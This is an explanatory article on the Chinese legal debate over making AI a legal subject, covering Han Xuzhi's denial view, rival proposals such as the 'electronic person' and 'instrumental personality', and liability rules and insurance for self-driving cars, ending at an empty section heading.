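# Han Xuzhi's critique of legal personhood for artificial intelligence

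## The proposals for AI legal personhood that Han Xuzhi opposed

Han Xuzhi (韩旭至) is a Chinese legal scholar at East China University of Political Science and Law in Shanghai. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, a draft statute that Zhang, Yang and other scholars put forward in 2024, lists Han, an associate professor, among its drafters. Around 2019 Han published an article in the journal of Anhui University. Its title appears to be 人工智能法律主体批判, roughly "A Critique of Artificial Intelligence as a Legal Subject". Han held that the law should not make AI a subject in its own right and that humans must remain answerable for what AI systems do.

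Han's article was part of a debate in Chinese law journals in the late 2010s over whether a sufficiently autonomous machine should be able to hold rights and owe duties, as a company can. Some scholars in favour also set out who would own what and who would pay.

### What a legal subject is

A legal subject (法律主体) is any person or thing the law treats as able to hold rights and owe duties in its own name. This status is called legal personhood. Cars, dogs and patents are objects, which subjects can own and sell. Subjects often have to pay for damage their objects cause. Legal personhood does not depend on intelligence. A newborn in China can own a flat, although a guardian has to sign all the papers.

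In 2019 Chinese civil law recognised three kinds of subject under the General Provisions of the Civil Law, which took effect in October 2017. Natural persons are human beings. Legal persons (法人) are organisations, such as companies, foundations and state bodies, that the law treats as subjects separate from their members. Unincorporated organisations, such as partnerships, can also sign contracts in their own name, but if their assets run out, the people behind them generally have to pay the remaining debts. The Civil Code replaced the General Provisions in 2021 and kept the same three kinds.

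The company is the standard example of a legal subject that is not human. Suppose a shipping company with ten shareholders ruins a cargo. The cargo's owner sues the company, which pays out of its own assets, and the shareholders lose at most what they put in. Even if all ten sold their shares the next day, the claim would still stand. Shi Jichun and Hu Liwen (史际春, 胡丽文, 2018), in *论法人* ("On the Legal Person"), describe this permanence with a Chinese saying about an iron barracks through which the soldiers come and go. Ye Liangfang (叶良芳, 2019), in *人工智能是适格的刑事责任主体吗？* ("Is AI a Qualified Subject of Criminal Responsibility?"), stresses risk instead, explaining that sea trade needed more capital than one person could safely stake and that the separate legal person limits what each investor can lose.

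The law treats a company as a person because this is useful, although nobody thinks it has a mind. Supporters of AI personhood could reason the same way. Chesterman (2020) finds in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* that arguments for AI personality typically take this practical form and compare AI systems with corporations.

### How the question reached the agenda

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robotics. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against personhood for AI, quotes the resolution's premise that the autonomy of robots "raises the question of their nature" under existing legal categories. Guo Shaofei (郭少飞, 2018), in *"电子人"法律主体论* ("The 'Electronic Person' as a Legal Subject"), traces the text to a draft that the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee issued in May 2016 and approved in January 2017. In paragraph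 59, the passage that drew attention, the Parliament asked the European Commission to examine several legal solutions, among them compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, a specific legal status for robots. Under that status, at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons" with a duty to make good the damage they cause.

This was a non-binding request to study an option. The EU then dropped the idea. In October 2020 the Parliament itself stated that AI systems do not need legal personality, and the AI Act of 2024 puts its duties on the people and organisations that build, sell and use such systems.

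In China, the government prompted the proposals. On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its development plan for a new generation of AI, in which it called for work to "clarify AI legal subjects and the related rights, duties and responsibilities". The Chinese wording (明确人工智能法律主体) is ambiguous. It could equally mean settling whether AI is a legal subject or settling which existing subjects, such as makers, owners or users, carry the rights and duties that AI gives rise to. Guo quotes the line as a reason for proposing a new kind of subject, but the second reading gives that proposal no support.

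In *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* ("A Critique of the Anti-Intellectual Turn in AI Legal Research"), Liu Yanhong (刘艳红, 2019) observed that criminal-law writing on AI had grown explosively since 2017, perhaps because of the policy signal in the State Council's plan, and complained that much of the wider literature merely stuck "AI" and "law" together. Ye describes a parallel debate among criminal lawyers over whether a robot that developed a will of its own and did serious harm outside its programming should itself bear criminal responsibility. Liu Xianquan and Hu Hejia maintained that it should, while others held that only human beings and legal persons can.

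By 2018, positions in civil law varied. *论机器人的法律人格* (2018) ("On the Legal Personality of Robots"), from the law school of Shanghai University, sorts the foreign literature into two groups. One regards robots as objects and either applies product liability to them or borrows the rules on animals. The other regards robots as subjects and either treats them as agents acting for someone else or gives them an electronic personality. The article itself proposes that AI remain an object in principle, but that the law treat it as a subject in specified situations through a legal fiction (拟制), a rule that treats something as what it is not for a practical purpose.

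Sun Zhanli (孙占利, 2018), in *智能机器人法律人格问题论析* ("An Analysis of the Legal Personality of Intelligent Robots"), expected that, as the technology matured, the law would first regard robots as tools, then rely on a theory of control, and finally resort to a legal fiction. Along the way, autonomous robots might hold a few particular rights, such as copyright, with the benefit in effect passing to the public domain.

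### Guo Shaofei's electronic person

In the third issue of *Oriental Law* (东方法学) for 2018, Guo, an associate professor at Henan Normal University, argued for the electronic person (电子人), a new type of subject alongside natural and legal persons. Guo defines it as a machine or system, built with electronic technology, that has features of human intelligence and acts autonomously.

The definition covers software without a body, which is one reason why Guo avoids the word "robot". It excludes plain automation, such as cash machines and automatic share-trading systems, which follow steps that humans fixed in advance and so remain objects. The threshold is still low. Guo argues that even weak AI, which falls short of human intelligence overall, already has some power to judge and decide within its program and is no longer wholly under human direction. Guo sets aside superintelligence as too remote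 to discuss.

The first argument is that governments have already begun to treat machines as persons. Guo gives four examples:

- In November 2010 Paro, a furry Japanese robot in the shape of a baby seal, received an entry in a household register, with its inventor as father.
- In February 2016 the US road safety regulator told Google that, under federal law, it could regard the company's self-driving system as the "driver" of the car.
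- In February 2017 the European Parliament passed its resolution.
- In October 2017 Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to Sophia, a talking robot that could imitate 62 facial expressions but could not move about freely.

Guo admits that such cases are few and that some are only suggestions. They are also weaker than they appear in the list. The American letter interpreted vehicle safety standards but did not allow the software to own anything or make it liable to anyone. Paro's registration and Sophia's citizenship were symbolic, and neither made a machine a party that could pay a debt.

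Guo's argument from history is sounder, within limits. The law has changed who counts as a legal subject many times. Roman law treated slaves as property. European courts tried animals, and Ye, an opponent of criminal responsibility for AI, cites a count of more than two hundred recorded trials between the ninth and nineteenth centuries, including that of some rats at Autun in 1522. Guo infers that legal personhood can be extended to electronic persons. Legislators could certainly do this, and *论机器人的法律人格* likewise finds no technical obstacle, but the history doesn't give them a reason to do it.

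Guo looks for that reason in three elements that existing subjects share: an underlying entity, capacity and morality. In the abstract, Guo says that electronic persons possess all three, but in the conclusion Guo claims only that there is "room" for each.

The argument about capacity and morality depends on how one tests for a mind. Guo proposes a test of outward behaviour, in which an ordinary adult compares what the machine does with what a person would do. By this test, a driverless car displays perception, judgement and decision much as a human driver does, because it adjusts its speed to the traffic, waits at red lights and steers around pedestrians. It matters little how the car produces this behaviour or whether it is aware of being aware.

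Guo then takes up the objection that the programmers made all these decisions beforehand, such as whether the software should protect the passenger or a pedestrian when a crash is unavoidable. Guo argues that the rule that settles this choice is part of the electronic person, which is independent of everyone else from the day it comes into being. The electronic person is therefore responsible for its own decisions, unless some responsibility can be traced to the developers or others. Otherwise, Guo fears, developers would face endless liability.

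Much of the scheme depends on this step, and Han's insistence on human responsibility conflicts directly with it. A rule that engineers wrote, tested and sold does not obviously stop being theirs when the car leaves the factory. Guo also grants that the electronic person's purposes are still weak and its responsibility still unclear, but attributes this to the present stage. Guo would confer the status first so that the missing qualities can develop.

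The economic argument is more modest and perhaps more persuasive. Guo imagines a care robot that notices its patient is short of household supplies and orders good but expensive ones, which the patient considers a waste of money. If the robot is an object, the patient bears all the consequences of the purchase. People in that position will trust their robots less and spend more effort supervising them. If the robot is an electronic person, it can count as the patient's agent, and the ordinary rules of agency apply. Guo expects these rules to lower the total cost of doing business. Some purchases would stray so far from normal trade, or from what the human really wanted, that they would be void or voidable, but Guo expects the resulting losses to be much smaller than the savings.

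When a human agent buys something without authority and the patient refuses to accept the deal, the shop can sue the agent, but suing a robot agent is worthwhile only if the robot has money.

Guo divides liability into two layers. The first is the electronic person, and the second is a responsible subject (责任主体), a person or organisation that has to answer in law for the harm. The responsible subject is liable only indirectly, and for less than it would be if the machine were treated as an object. Guo presents this reduction as an incentive to develop AI. It resembles the limited liability that a company offers its shareholders. Unless the machine has its own assets or insurance, the victim will bear the loss that the responsible subject no longer covers.

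Guo's electronic person could make contracts, either as a party or as someone's agent, and would be liable for harm resulting from its own decisions. The proposal is least developed on ownership. Guo says the law still needs rules on the machine's property and on the basis of its liability.

### Xu Zhongyuan's instrumental personality

Xu Zhongyuan (许中缘), of Central South University, proposed a much narrower form of legal personhood. *论智能汽车侵权责任立法* ("On Legislation for Tort Liability Involving Intelligent Cars"), published in the journal 法学 (2019, no. 4), deals only with compensating people injured by such cars. It builds on a 2018 article in which Xu argued that intelligent robots need an "instrumental personality" (工具性人格), a limited status that makes an AI system a legal subject only so far as this serves human purposes. Xu calls the cars "intelligent" rather than "driverless" because the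 driverless cars of the time still needed a driver, who has a part in the scheme.

Feng Jue (馮珏) summarises the proposal in *自動走行車による事故の責任分担時の財産基礎* ("The Property Basis for Allocating Liability in Accidents Involving Self-Driving Cars"). The makers, developers and drivers would set up a fund for the car. The law would recognise the car's instrumental personality, and the fund would become the car's own liability assets, which would cover compensation for accidents caused by automated driving.

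If such a car hits a pedestrian while the software is steering, under ordinary rules the victim may have to find out whether the driver was careless or the product defective, and the driver and the maker have every reason to blame each other. Under Xu's scheme, the car could own its fund, and the victim could sue the car itself for damage it does on the road. According to Feng's summary, the car needs no other powers, such as buying goods, holding copyrights or acting as an agent. All the money would come from people and companies.

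Xu's scheme does not depend on Guo's claims about machine judgement, so showing that a car has no will answers Guo without refuting Xu. Feng connects the scheme with the view that civil status follows from economic usefulness. On this view, the law should recognise a new subject where doing so serves the public interest and the interests of the parties, provided that it does not shift costs onto another group. Xu's critics therefore have to show that the fund would work as well without legal personality, or that the scheme would leave somebody worse off. Feng, who opposes the scheme, puts the burden of proof on its supporters and finds that most of them have offered little beyond the comparison with companies.

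Shi Guanbin (石冠彬, 2018), in *论智能机器人创作物的著作权保护* ("On Copyright Protection for the Creations of Intelligent Robots"), also ties personality to a pool of money. Shi would let a robot own more than Xu's car could, by earning property through its creative work and other labour. The owner holds this property on the robot's behalf, and the robot can never spend it itself. If the robot harms someone, the property automatically becomes available to the victim, but compulsory insurance pays first.

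In *基于功能性视角的人工智能法律人格再审视* ("Revisiting the Legal Personality of AI from a Functional Perspective"), Yuan Zeng (袁曾, 2020) also defends a limited legal personality and would make "piercing the veil of AI" the primary rule for assigning liability. The phrase comes from company law, where a court pierces the corporate veil when it disregards the company and holds its shareholders liable. If that is the primary rule, the personality gives the people behind the machine little protection from liability, and it is unclear what purpose it still serves.

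In *人工智能民事主体资格论* (2019) ("On the Civil Subject Status of AI"), Shi Guanbin argues that no legal principle prevents AI personhood and that compulsory insurance could supply the assets an AI would need, much as registered capital does for a company. But Shi saw no urgency, because existing law could still handle the problems AI was causing, and thought the decision should depend on which choice would better serve human interests.

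## Han's arguments against making AI a legal subject, and the replies

Chinese legal writers call Han's position the denial view (否定说). Han can safely be credited with this position, but not with any particular argument for it. The arguments below come from other scholars who reached the same conclusion, several of them in 2019, and Han may have put them differently or left some out.

The most systematic of these scholars is Feng Jie (冯洁, 2019), whose article *人工智能体法律主体地位的法理反思* ("A Jurisprudential Reflection on the Legal Subject Status of AI Entities") appeared in the fourth issue of *Oriental Law* that year. (Feng Jue, who summarised Xu's scheme for intelligent cars, is a different scholar.) Feng Jie sets two conditions for being a legal subject. The factual condition is a capacity of will, meaning the entity must actually be able to use rights and carry out duties. The normative condition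 is that the law has good reason to give it the status. Slavery shows that meeting the factual condition isn't enough, because slaves could understand and choose as well as their owners but the law still refused them the status.

Feng Jie also rejects any intermediate status, such as the "quasi-person" with a few rights and duties that some writers had suggested for robots. Feng Jie argues that an entity must be a subject before anyone can ask how many rights it has, so even a limited personality has to meet both conditions in full.

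### Will and understanding

Feng Jie argues that an entity can use a right only if it knows that it has the right and that others owe it something, and can choose whether to insist on what it is owed. It can carry out a duty only if it knows what the law demands and can adjust its conduct with the penalty in mind.

Feng Jie applies this to chimpanzees before turning to robots. Chimpanzees share almost 99% of human DNA, recognise themselves in mirrors and grieve for dead relatives, but Feng Jie argues that they have no grasp of "ought". A chimpanzee that is beaten for snatching another's banana learns that it can't do this without pain, but not that it shouldn't do it. The law consists of meanings of this second kind. The same signature may conclude a marriage, transfer a house or vouch for a statement, and the movement of the pen doesn't show which.

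Feng Jie classes robots with chimpanzees. The argument concerns "strong AI", meaning systems that work out their own rules from examples. Many writers reserve the term for machines with minds like ours, but Feng Jie's definition is easier to meet, and plenty of software already met it by 2019. Feng Jie grants that such systems have self-knowledge, some power of choice and the ability to correct themselves, but their rules are only regularities. A sentencing program can match a new case to an old one and report the old sentence to a judge without understanding why similar cases deserve similar treatment.

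If this is right, it defeats the case for the electronic person, whose supporters test for a mind by comparing outward behaviour. But the factual condition would also exclude some humans. Shi Guanbin, who defends the possibility of AI personhood, points out that legal systems everywhere count people without capacity for civil conduct as legal subjects. In China these include children under eight. A newborn knows nothing of rights and cannot adjust its behaviour to avoid a penalty, so it fails Feng Jie's test more plainly than an adult chimpanzee does. The obvious reply is that a guardian's will stands in for the baby's, and Feng Jie uses the same comparison with a ward and its statutory agent to explain how companies act. But once the law accepts someone else's will as a substitute, lacking a will is not enough by itself to exclude an entity from being a legal subject.

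Other versions of the argument rest on what AI could do when they were made. Ye Liangfang argued that AI could excel in a single field but faced an almost insurmountable technical barrier between fields. That barrier no longer exists. In 2026 one general-purpose model can write software, prove theorems and draft a lease, and as an agent it can carry out a long task online without instructions at each step.

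Liu Yanhong used five abilities to distinguish real AI from mere automation such as cash machines: communicating, knowing oneself, knowing the outside world, pursuing goals and creating. On an ordinary reading, today's agents have at least four of these abilities, though people still dispute whether they have self-knowledge in any deep sense. Feng Jie's position was more durable. Feng works from nearly the same list and accepts that strong AI has all five features, but still denies it personhood.

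Feng Jie's sentencing example is nevertheless dated. A current chatbot can explain why like cases deserve like sentences, and it can tell "may" from "can". It is harder to say whether it understands what it is explaining. Developers train such models partly by rewarding some answers and penalising others, which is close to Feng Jie's picture of the chimpanzee and the banana, but children also learn "ought" partly through praise and scolding. Better performance can't settle the question, because the argument has shifted from what machines do to what underlies their behaviour. Ye had already made part of that argument by claiming that AI can never be conscious or feel the pain of punishment, which no benchmark can refute and no court could check.

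*有限理性存在者* (2024) ("Beings of Limited Reason") defends robot rights on the ground that human reason is limited too, so robots should need only limited reason to qualify. It attributes limited reason to robots with a "counterfactual" causal ability, roughly the ability to work out what would have happened had things gone otherwise. It proposes sorting these robots into several levels of legal subject according to human dignity and legal need. This is the sliding scale that Feng Jie rejects. Chinese law grades people's capacity to act, so a ten-year-old can do more than a toddler and less than an adult, but all three are equally legal subjects. The comparison with children is therefore not enough to justify ranking the subjects themselves.

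### The comparison with companies

Feng Jie answers the argument that companies are subjects without minds by saying that a company does meet the factual condition, because human beings supply its will. A company's charter sets out who may do what in its name. When the director signs a lease within those powers, the law treats the signature as the company's own, a technique Feng Jie calls attribution (归入). The company's rights are its members' collective rights, and its debts come out of money that the members pooled.

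A robot differs from a company because people build it but it is not composed of people. It has no members, and no director acts for it. If the law attributes anything, it attributes the machine's behaviour to a human being rather than a human's acts to the machine. Liu Yanhong makes the same point about crime, arguing that corporate crime is no precedent for a machine that forms intentions outside human control, because a company's leaders decide together to commit its offences.

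Opponents of AI personhood disagree about whether a company has a will of its own. In *人工智能法律主体论的法理反思* ("A Jurisprudential Reflection on the Theory of AI as a Legal Subject"), Liu Lianjun (刘练军) defines a subject by three features: it has a will, it exists as an end and it can discipline itself. According to Liu Lianjun, AI has none of these, but a company has all three, including an independent will. This contradicts Feng Jie's view that the only wills in a company are those of the people running it. Supporters of AI personhood could build on either view. Feng Jie's implies that an entity with no will can be a subject provided people supply one, while Liu Lianjun's implies that something that isn't human can have a will, so the dispute is about which things do.

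The history of legal personality also counts against a strict reading of Feng Jie's point. *Beyond Personhood* traces it from Roman law through companies and trusts to features of the natural environment, and argues that it has served practical purposes of government rather than reflecting moral agency. New Zealand's Whanganui River, for example, became a legal person under a 2017 Act. The river does not consist of people, but the Act provides for two people to speak in its name, and a legislature could do the same for an AI system.

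The river still differs from the robot in a way that favours the opponents. The river's representatives make decisions that count as the river's, whereas an AI agent has already acted, perhaps by placing an order or driving into a cyclist, before any representative decides anything. Appointing a person to speak for it afterwards doesn't turn the machine's act into a human one.

*确立人工智能法律主体地位的再思考* (2024) ("Rethinking the Establishment of AI's Legal Subject Status") tries to close this gap with family law. The proposal relies on generative AI's new abilities, such as understanding, and on the growth of models towards the scale of the human brain. It argues that the denial view is logically incoherent, as are the theories that treat AI as an agent or give it a restricted personality. A legal fiction would make AI a person with limited capacity for civil conduct, the category that covers Chinese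 children aged eight to seventeen. AI would have a guardian, and the rules on guardians and wards would govern its dealings with others.

The comparison with children fits in one respect, because children also do things their guardians never chose. But under the Civil Code, when a child with limited capacity injures somebody, compensation comes first from any property the child has, and the guardian pays the rest. Guardians who have done their duty may have their liability reduced. Most AI systems would own nothing, so a human being or a company would usually pay, as under the denial view.

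Guardianship also exists to benefit the ward, and the Code requires guardians to act in the ward's best interests. Applied literally, this rule would require the owner of a delivery robot to put the robot's interests before those of the business. If lawmakers dropped the duty because robots have no interests to protect, the guardian would just be an owner who is liable for a machine.

### Human dignity and the purpose of law

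Several of the opponents that Shi surveys start from Kant's principle that a human being is an end and never merely a means. They consider AI a means and fear that putting it in the same legal category as people would reduce people to the level of things. Shi replies that companies have long had legal personality while remaining tools for making their owners money, and that this has not harmed human beings. Shi reads civil codes as tying personality to the capacity to hold rights rather than to moral worth.

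That reply answers the sweeping form of the objection well, but a narrower form survives, best illustrated by Saudi Arabia's grant of citizenship to the robot Sophia. Liu Yanhong notes that women there did not yet have the legal right to drive on their own, and regards the grant as a marketing stunt that also distracted from the country's record on women's rights. Liu quotes the technologist Kai-Fu Lee, an AI enthusiast, who called it a humiliation for humanity to make a citizen of a machine that could only match patterns. The grant was injurious because it gave a machine an honour that the state had partly withheld from people. This objection does not apply to a liability fund for cars, which confers no honour even if it has legal personality.

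In *生成式人工智能主体资质的本体论辨析* (2025) ("An Ontological Analysis of the Subject Qualification of Generative AI"), Li Ling, Bai Shuoyang and Xiong Siqi of Fudan University argue that the question should not be decided by usefulness at all. They complain that both camps weigh practical functions against the state of the technology and never ask what makes something a subject. Drawing on the history of ideas, they conclude that generative AI cannot be a subject, have dignity or bear responsibility, and that only human beings can.

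This argument doesn't depend on what AI can do, so better models wouldn't weaken it. But it doesn't directly address the proposals it opposes. Xu's instrumental personality, for example, doesn't attribute dignity to the car. To refute Xu's proposal, Li and colleagues would also have to show that anything without moral personality must lack legal personality, and the ordinary limited company is a counterexample. Chen Simin and Cai Chang (2024), in *论人工智能民事主体资格之否定* ("On Denying AI the Status of a Civil Subject"), appeal to equality, which is closer to the legal question. They argue that civil subjects must be equals, and that a thing that exists to serve people and has no independent will cannot be an equal. Yet a wholly owned subsidiary also exists to serve its parent company, and the two are equals before a civil court.

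The legal-fiction camp has adopted its opponents' premise that the whole system of legal subjects is built around human beings. *人工智能法律拟制主体地位再探* (2024) ("Further Exploration of the Subject Status of AI as a Legal Fiction") draws two rules from this premise: lawmakers should model any new subject on the human person by analogy, and they should create one only to protect human interests. It then argues that a fictional AI subject satisfies both rules, improves efficiency and order taken together, and is the only workable solution left. The fiction would have limits, and the law would need rules on how such a subject begins and ends, who supervises it, what it owns, how it pays for harm and how to prevent harm.

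So the human purpose of law leaves the question open, and the answer depends on the consequences, as it does under Feng Jie's normative condition. Feng Jie gives the example of a dog owner who sets aside money, declares it the dog's own property, and tells a passer-by whom the dog has bitten that the dog is independently liable up to that amount. The owner is plainly avoiding part of the compensation. An AI subject with a small fund would let its owner do the same, and the machine's intelligence would make no difference to the victim. Requiring a supervisor to cover the shortfall would solve the problem, but it would also remove most of the reason for creating the new subject.

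### Whether personhood solves anything

The shortest argument for the denial view is that personhood is unnecessary. Feng Jie lists three ways to compensate a robot's victims: owners, makers or users can pay them directly, set up a compensation fund, or buy compulsory insurance. None of these requires the robot to be a legal person. The fund is especially awkward for Xu because it can itself be a legal person of a kind that already exists in law, so the victim can sue the fund without the car being a legal person.

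Shi proposes practical rules for the compulsory insurance scheme. Every robot would be insured before it left the factory, and the owner could insure it again after the insurer had paid out. If insurers refused, the robot would have to withdraw from civil life, and an owner who let it continue uninsured would be jointly liable for everything it did.

The last rule is clever because it lets insurers decide which robots are too dangerous to trade. The robot's earnings, the scheme's second source of money, are a weaker safeguard because Shi lets the owner dispose of them, and the owner has a strong incentive to keep the account empty. In practice, the victim could claim on the insurance policy or, if it had lapsed, against the owner. Both claims would be possible without making the robot a legal person, as they are for cars and, in some places, dogs.

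Shi, who saw no urgent need for AI personhood, comes close to conceding this. Lawyers can treat a robot's poem as the work of the person who used the robot as a tool, and product liability or special insurance can cover accidents with self-driving cars. Shi adds that apparently no scholar had proposed personhood as the answer to such accidents, overlooking Xu's article of the same year. Shi still wants theorists to lay the groundwork for personhood in case lawmakers ever want the option. However, Shi considers it foolish to imagine that human laws could govern an AI that really thought for itself.

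Liu Yanhong is more dismissive, and argues with well-chosen examples that much of the literature discusses false problems (伪问题). When a machine killed a worker at a Volkswagen factory in Germany in 2015, writers treated the death as the first killing by a robot. Liu calls it an industrial accident involving an ordinary automatic machine, and says that by the same reasoning, a tractor injuring a farmer would have been a problem of AI law. Liu also cites articles on theft in "the age of AI" that are about cash machines, which China has had since 1987, and others that ask whether dismantling the robot Sophia would be murder.

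The serious argument behind the mockery is that a legal subject must be able to bear duties as well as hold rights. Liu asks whether an AI that held copyright in its work could sue a developer who published it under another name, whether engineers would need the AI's consent to change its code, and whether anybody would still own the AI. On duties, Liu argues that insurance and funds are human money, so the liability they cover is human liability. Nor would deleting data or replacing programs amount to criminal punishment, since repair shops do both every day without a conviction. Liu also sees a paradox in writing laws now for a future AI that surpasses us, since it would hardly accept a framework drafted by its inferiors.

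The charge of false problems has held up only in part. Liu doubted that truly autonomous AI was near enough to be worth legislating for, but agents that make long series of decisions without supervision are now in everyday use. Guo's care robot was a thought experiment in 2018, but software agents can now do the shopping, and courts will need to decide who is party to the contract. Liu also made a narrower claim, which greater autonomy doesn't refute, that AI leaves the basic doctrines of law intact and only raises the question of how to apply them in new settings. A court can hold that the customer who switched the agent on is bound by its order, or that the company offering the agent must bear the loss, without recognizing a new kind of legal person.

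Chen and Cai point out that AI can be copied and so lacks the individuality a subject needs to act in its own name. This practical objection has grown stronger as the technology has improved since 2019, when it was natural to picture a robot as one machine in one place. A provider today may run thousands of copies of the same model at once, each for a different customer, and may replace the model next month. If one copy causes a loss, the defendant might be that copy, the model, or all the copies together, and the copy may have stopped running before anyone brings a claim.

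The natural reply is to require registration. Shi reports that Peng Chengxin and Chen Jidong would have lawmakers consider it as a formal requirement for AI personality, alongside a capacity of will and property of the AI's own. A register could record which system counts as one subject, much as a company register does for companies. Registration would help a victim only if it also led to a fund that remained available after the provider deleted the copy or replaced the model. The fund would then have the lasting legal identity, and on Feng Jie's argument it could already have been a legal person.

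## Keeping responsibility with humans, from self-driving cars to generative AI

If a self-driving car is not a legal subject, lawmakers must still decide who pays when it hits someone. Han argues that a human being or a human organisation must always answer for what an AI system does. *The Liability Structure of Automated Driving* (2019), which appears to be Han's work, gives detailed rules for self-driving cars. It accepts that no self-driving car will avoid every accident and asks lawmakers to deal with the consequences in the Civil Code, which China was then drafting.

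### Liability for self-driving cars

The article separates highly automated cars from driverless ones. If a highly automated car causes an accident, its producer and user are jointly liable. If the car is driverless, the producer alone is liable, which makes sense because the people inside have no more control than passengers in a taxi. Anyone who converts an ordinary car into a self-driving one counts as its producer.

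These rules would change whom victims sue. Shen Jianbo (沈建波, 2024) explains in *中国における自動運転車による交通事故責任についての考察（1）* ("A Study of Liability for Traffic Accidents Involving Self-Driving Cars in China") that victims in China usually pursue the driver. The traffic police issue a certificate that assigns a party 100%, 70%, 50% or 30% of the responsibility, and judges generally follow it. Suing the manufacturer is harder, because the victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two. The 2019 article would have courts presume the causal link and shift the burden of proof, since an injured pedestrian can hardly reconstruct what the software did just before the crash, whereas the producer is likely to have the data.

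The article proposes judging defects partly by what a reasonable consumer expects, and Chinese courts already tend to do the same. Shen describes a Henan case in which a firework flew sideways and destroyed a man's right eye. The manufacturer submitted inspection reports showing that its fireworks met the official standards, but the court still found a defect because the firework was unreasonably dangerous. By the same reasoning, a car could pass every official test and still be defective.

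Under China's Product Quality Law, producers are not liable for a defect if they prove that science could not have revealed it when they put the product on the market. The article would deny this defence to the makers of self-driving cars. They could otherwise invoke it after almost any strange accident, because a system that learns from examples can behave in ways its engineers did not foresee.

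The money would come from three layers of insurance:

- compulsory insurance, which the car's owner or keeper buys
- commercial motor insurance, which the user or the producer buys
- product liability insurance, which the producer or the seller buys

Zhang Jiaji, Tie Yiran and Zhou Xin (2025) later reached a similar position in the journal *Jianghan Academic* (江汉学术). They argue that AI should not be a legal subject, and they base liability for self-driving cars on compulsory insurance that the production side takes out.

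### A worked example

In a hypothetical accident, a driverless car hits a pedestrian who did nothing wrong and causes a loss of 1,000,000 yuan. If the car is an electronic person with a fund of 300,000 yuan and no other insurance, the pedestrian wins the lawsuit, collects the 300,000 and has no one to sue for the other 700,000.

Now suppose the car is an object. The compulsory insurer pays 200,000 yuan and the commercial insurer another 500,000. The producer owes the remaining 300,000, which its product liability insurer may pay. If the commercial policy has lapsed, the producer owes 800,000.

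China's current rules place liability on different parties. Under Article 76 of the Road Traffic Safety Law, the compulsory insurer pays first, up to its limit. Shenzhen's regulation on self-driving cars then makes the owner and the manager liable if the car had no driver. They can recover the money from the manufacturer or seller if the car was defective. Shen finds that the city's lawmakers did not adequately explain why owners and managers should be liable first.

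| Arrangement | Fund or insurers pay (yuan) | A person or company still owes (yuan) | Victim bears (yuan) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Electronic person with nobody behind it | 300,000 | 0 | 700,000 |
| Electronic person with a company liable for the shortfall | 300,000 | 700,000 | 0, if the company can pay |
| Producer liable, all three policies in force | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Producer liable, compulsory policy only | 200,000 | 800,000 | 0, if the producer can pay |
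| Shenzhen's rule, compulsory policy only | 200,000 | 800,000 | 0, if the owner or manager can pay |

The comparison depends on the size of the fund. An electronic person with 1,000,000 yuan would pay in full, while an owner with no savings might pay nothing beyond the insurance. Human liability is safer for the victim mainly because it isn't capped, so when the insurance runs out, the victim can still claim against somebody's other assets. A manufacturer usually has many more assets than the owner of one car, which favours the 2019 article's rule over Shenzhen's.

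One issue earlier, the same journal had published the opposite proposal. *自动驾驶汽车侵权责任问题研究* (2019) ("A Study on the Tort Liability for Self-Driving Vehicles") argues for making the car a legal person. For a privately used car, insurance would pay first. If the damages exceeded the insurance limit, the police would assess the car's responsibility as the "driver", and the car would pay from its own property. It could then recover the money from the designer, maker, seller or user. For cars in public use, the industry would pay jointly through a fund.

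In the hypothetical case, a car with 300,000 yuan of its own and 200,000 yuan of insurance would still leave the pedestrian 500,000 yuan short. To claim against its maker, the car would also need a human to hire the lawyer and run the case. If the maker ought to pay in the end, it would be simpler to let the pedestrian sue the maker directly.

### Weaver's case for letting AI pay

John Frank Weaver, a lawyer in New Hampshire, makes a stronger case for the other side in a book chapter that Zheng Zhifeng translated into Chinese as *人工智能机器人的法律责任* (2019) ("The Legal Liability of AI Robots"). Zheng later helped draft the 2024 scholars' law with Han. Weaver would keep humans liable in most accidents. A surgeon who fails to supervise an AI surgeon would be liable, as would a company that sells a badly programmed machine. The AI itself would be liable only when nobody is at fault and the product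 has no defect.

Weaver illustrates this with two self-driving cars on a motorway. A deer runs in front of the left-hand car, which swerves right. The right-hand car swerves to avoid the left-hand car and hits a tree, breaking a passenger's arm. Both systems choose the safest option open to them, and any other choice by the right-hand car would have injured more people.

Weaver considers three possible payers. Owners are a poor choice because they did nothing wrong and bought the car so that they would not have to watch the road. Weaver compares making the person who starts the car pay with making a lift passenger pay for pressing the button. Manufacturers are also a poor choice, since their machine worked properly and having to pay anyway might stop them from developing new ones. That leaves the AI, which would pay through either insurance or a reserve fund. If insurance were compulsory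 for each machine, the victim could collect up to the limit of that machine's cover, and the owner and manufacturer would owe nothing more. Alternatively, a charge on every sale would finance a reserve fund for the whole industry.

Victims would need to prove only that they suffered a loss and that the AI caused it, which would help people who cannot afford a long lawsuit over software. In exchange, they would accept less money than a court might award, as injured workers do under American workers' compensation. In the invented case, a machine insured for 300,000 yuan would again leave the pedestrian 700,000 yuan short. An industry-wide reserve could pay more because it doesn't depend on one machine's policy.

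Weaver acknowledges that owners, makers and developers would finance both schemes. Legal personality therefore brings in no extra money, as with Shi Guanbin's compulsory insurance. It explains why the owner's and maker's liability stops at a fixed sum, but a statute could set the same cap without making the machine a person. The lift comparison also weakens Weaver's argument, since passengers don't pay when a lift falls, even though lifts aren't legal persons.

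The worry about innovation is harder to dismiss, because strict liability makes a product more expensive to sell. Recent commercial offers suggest that large makers can bear some of this cost. Gasgoo's 2026 trade report *Two Companies Underwrite Risk, Industry Stays Silent* describes offers by the carmaker BYD and the technology company Huawei to pay for accidents during normal use of their assisted-driving systems, including injuries and damage to third parties. Huawei's cover lasts one or three years, depending on when the customer bought the package. The companies wrote these terms themselves, and the rest of the industry stayed silent, according to the report's title, so the offers provide little evidence of how a small firm would cope with unlimited liability.

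Chinese lawmakers are also moving some duties to manufacturers. *Guide to Provisions Relevant to Automated Driving*, an unofficial guide to a 2026 draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, summarises Article 97. Under that article, the manufacturer or importer is responsible for traffic violations that occur while automated driving is active, unless it proves that the automated function had nothing to do with the violation. The rule concerns violations such as running a red light and does not by itself decide who compensates an injured pedestrian. The draft keeps compulsory insurance and provides for the police to retrieve the vehicle's data after a crash. The ordinary rules apply when a driver uses only an assistance function, so BYD's and Huawei's promises go beyond what those rules require.

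### The responsibility gap

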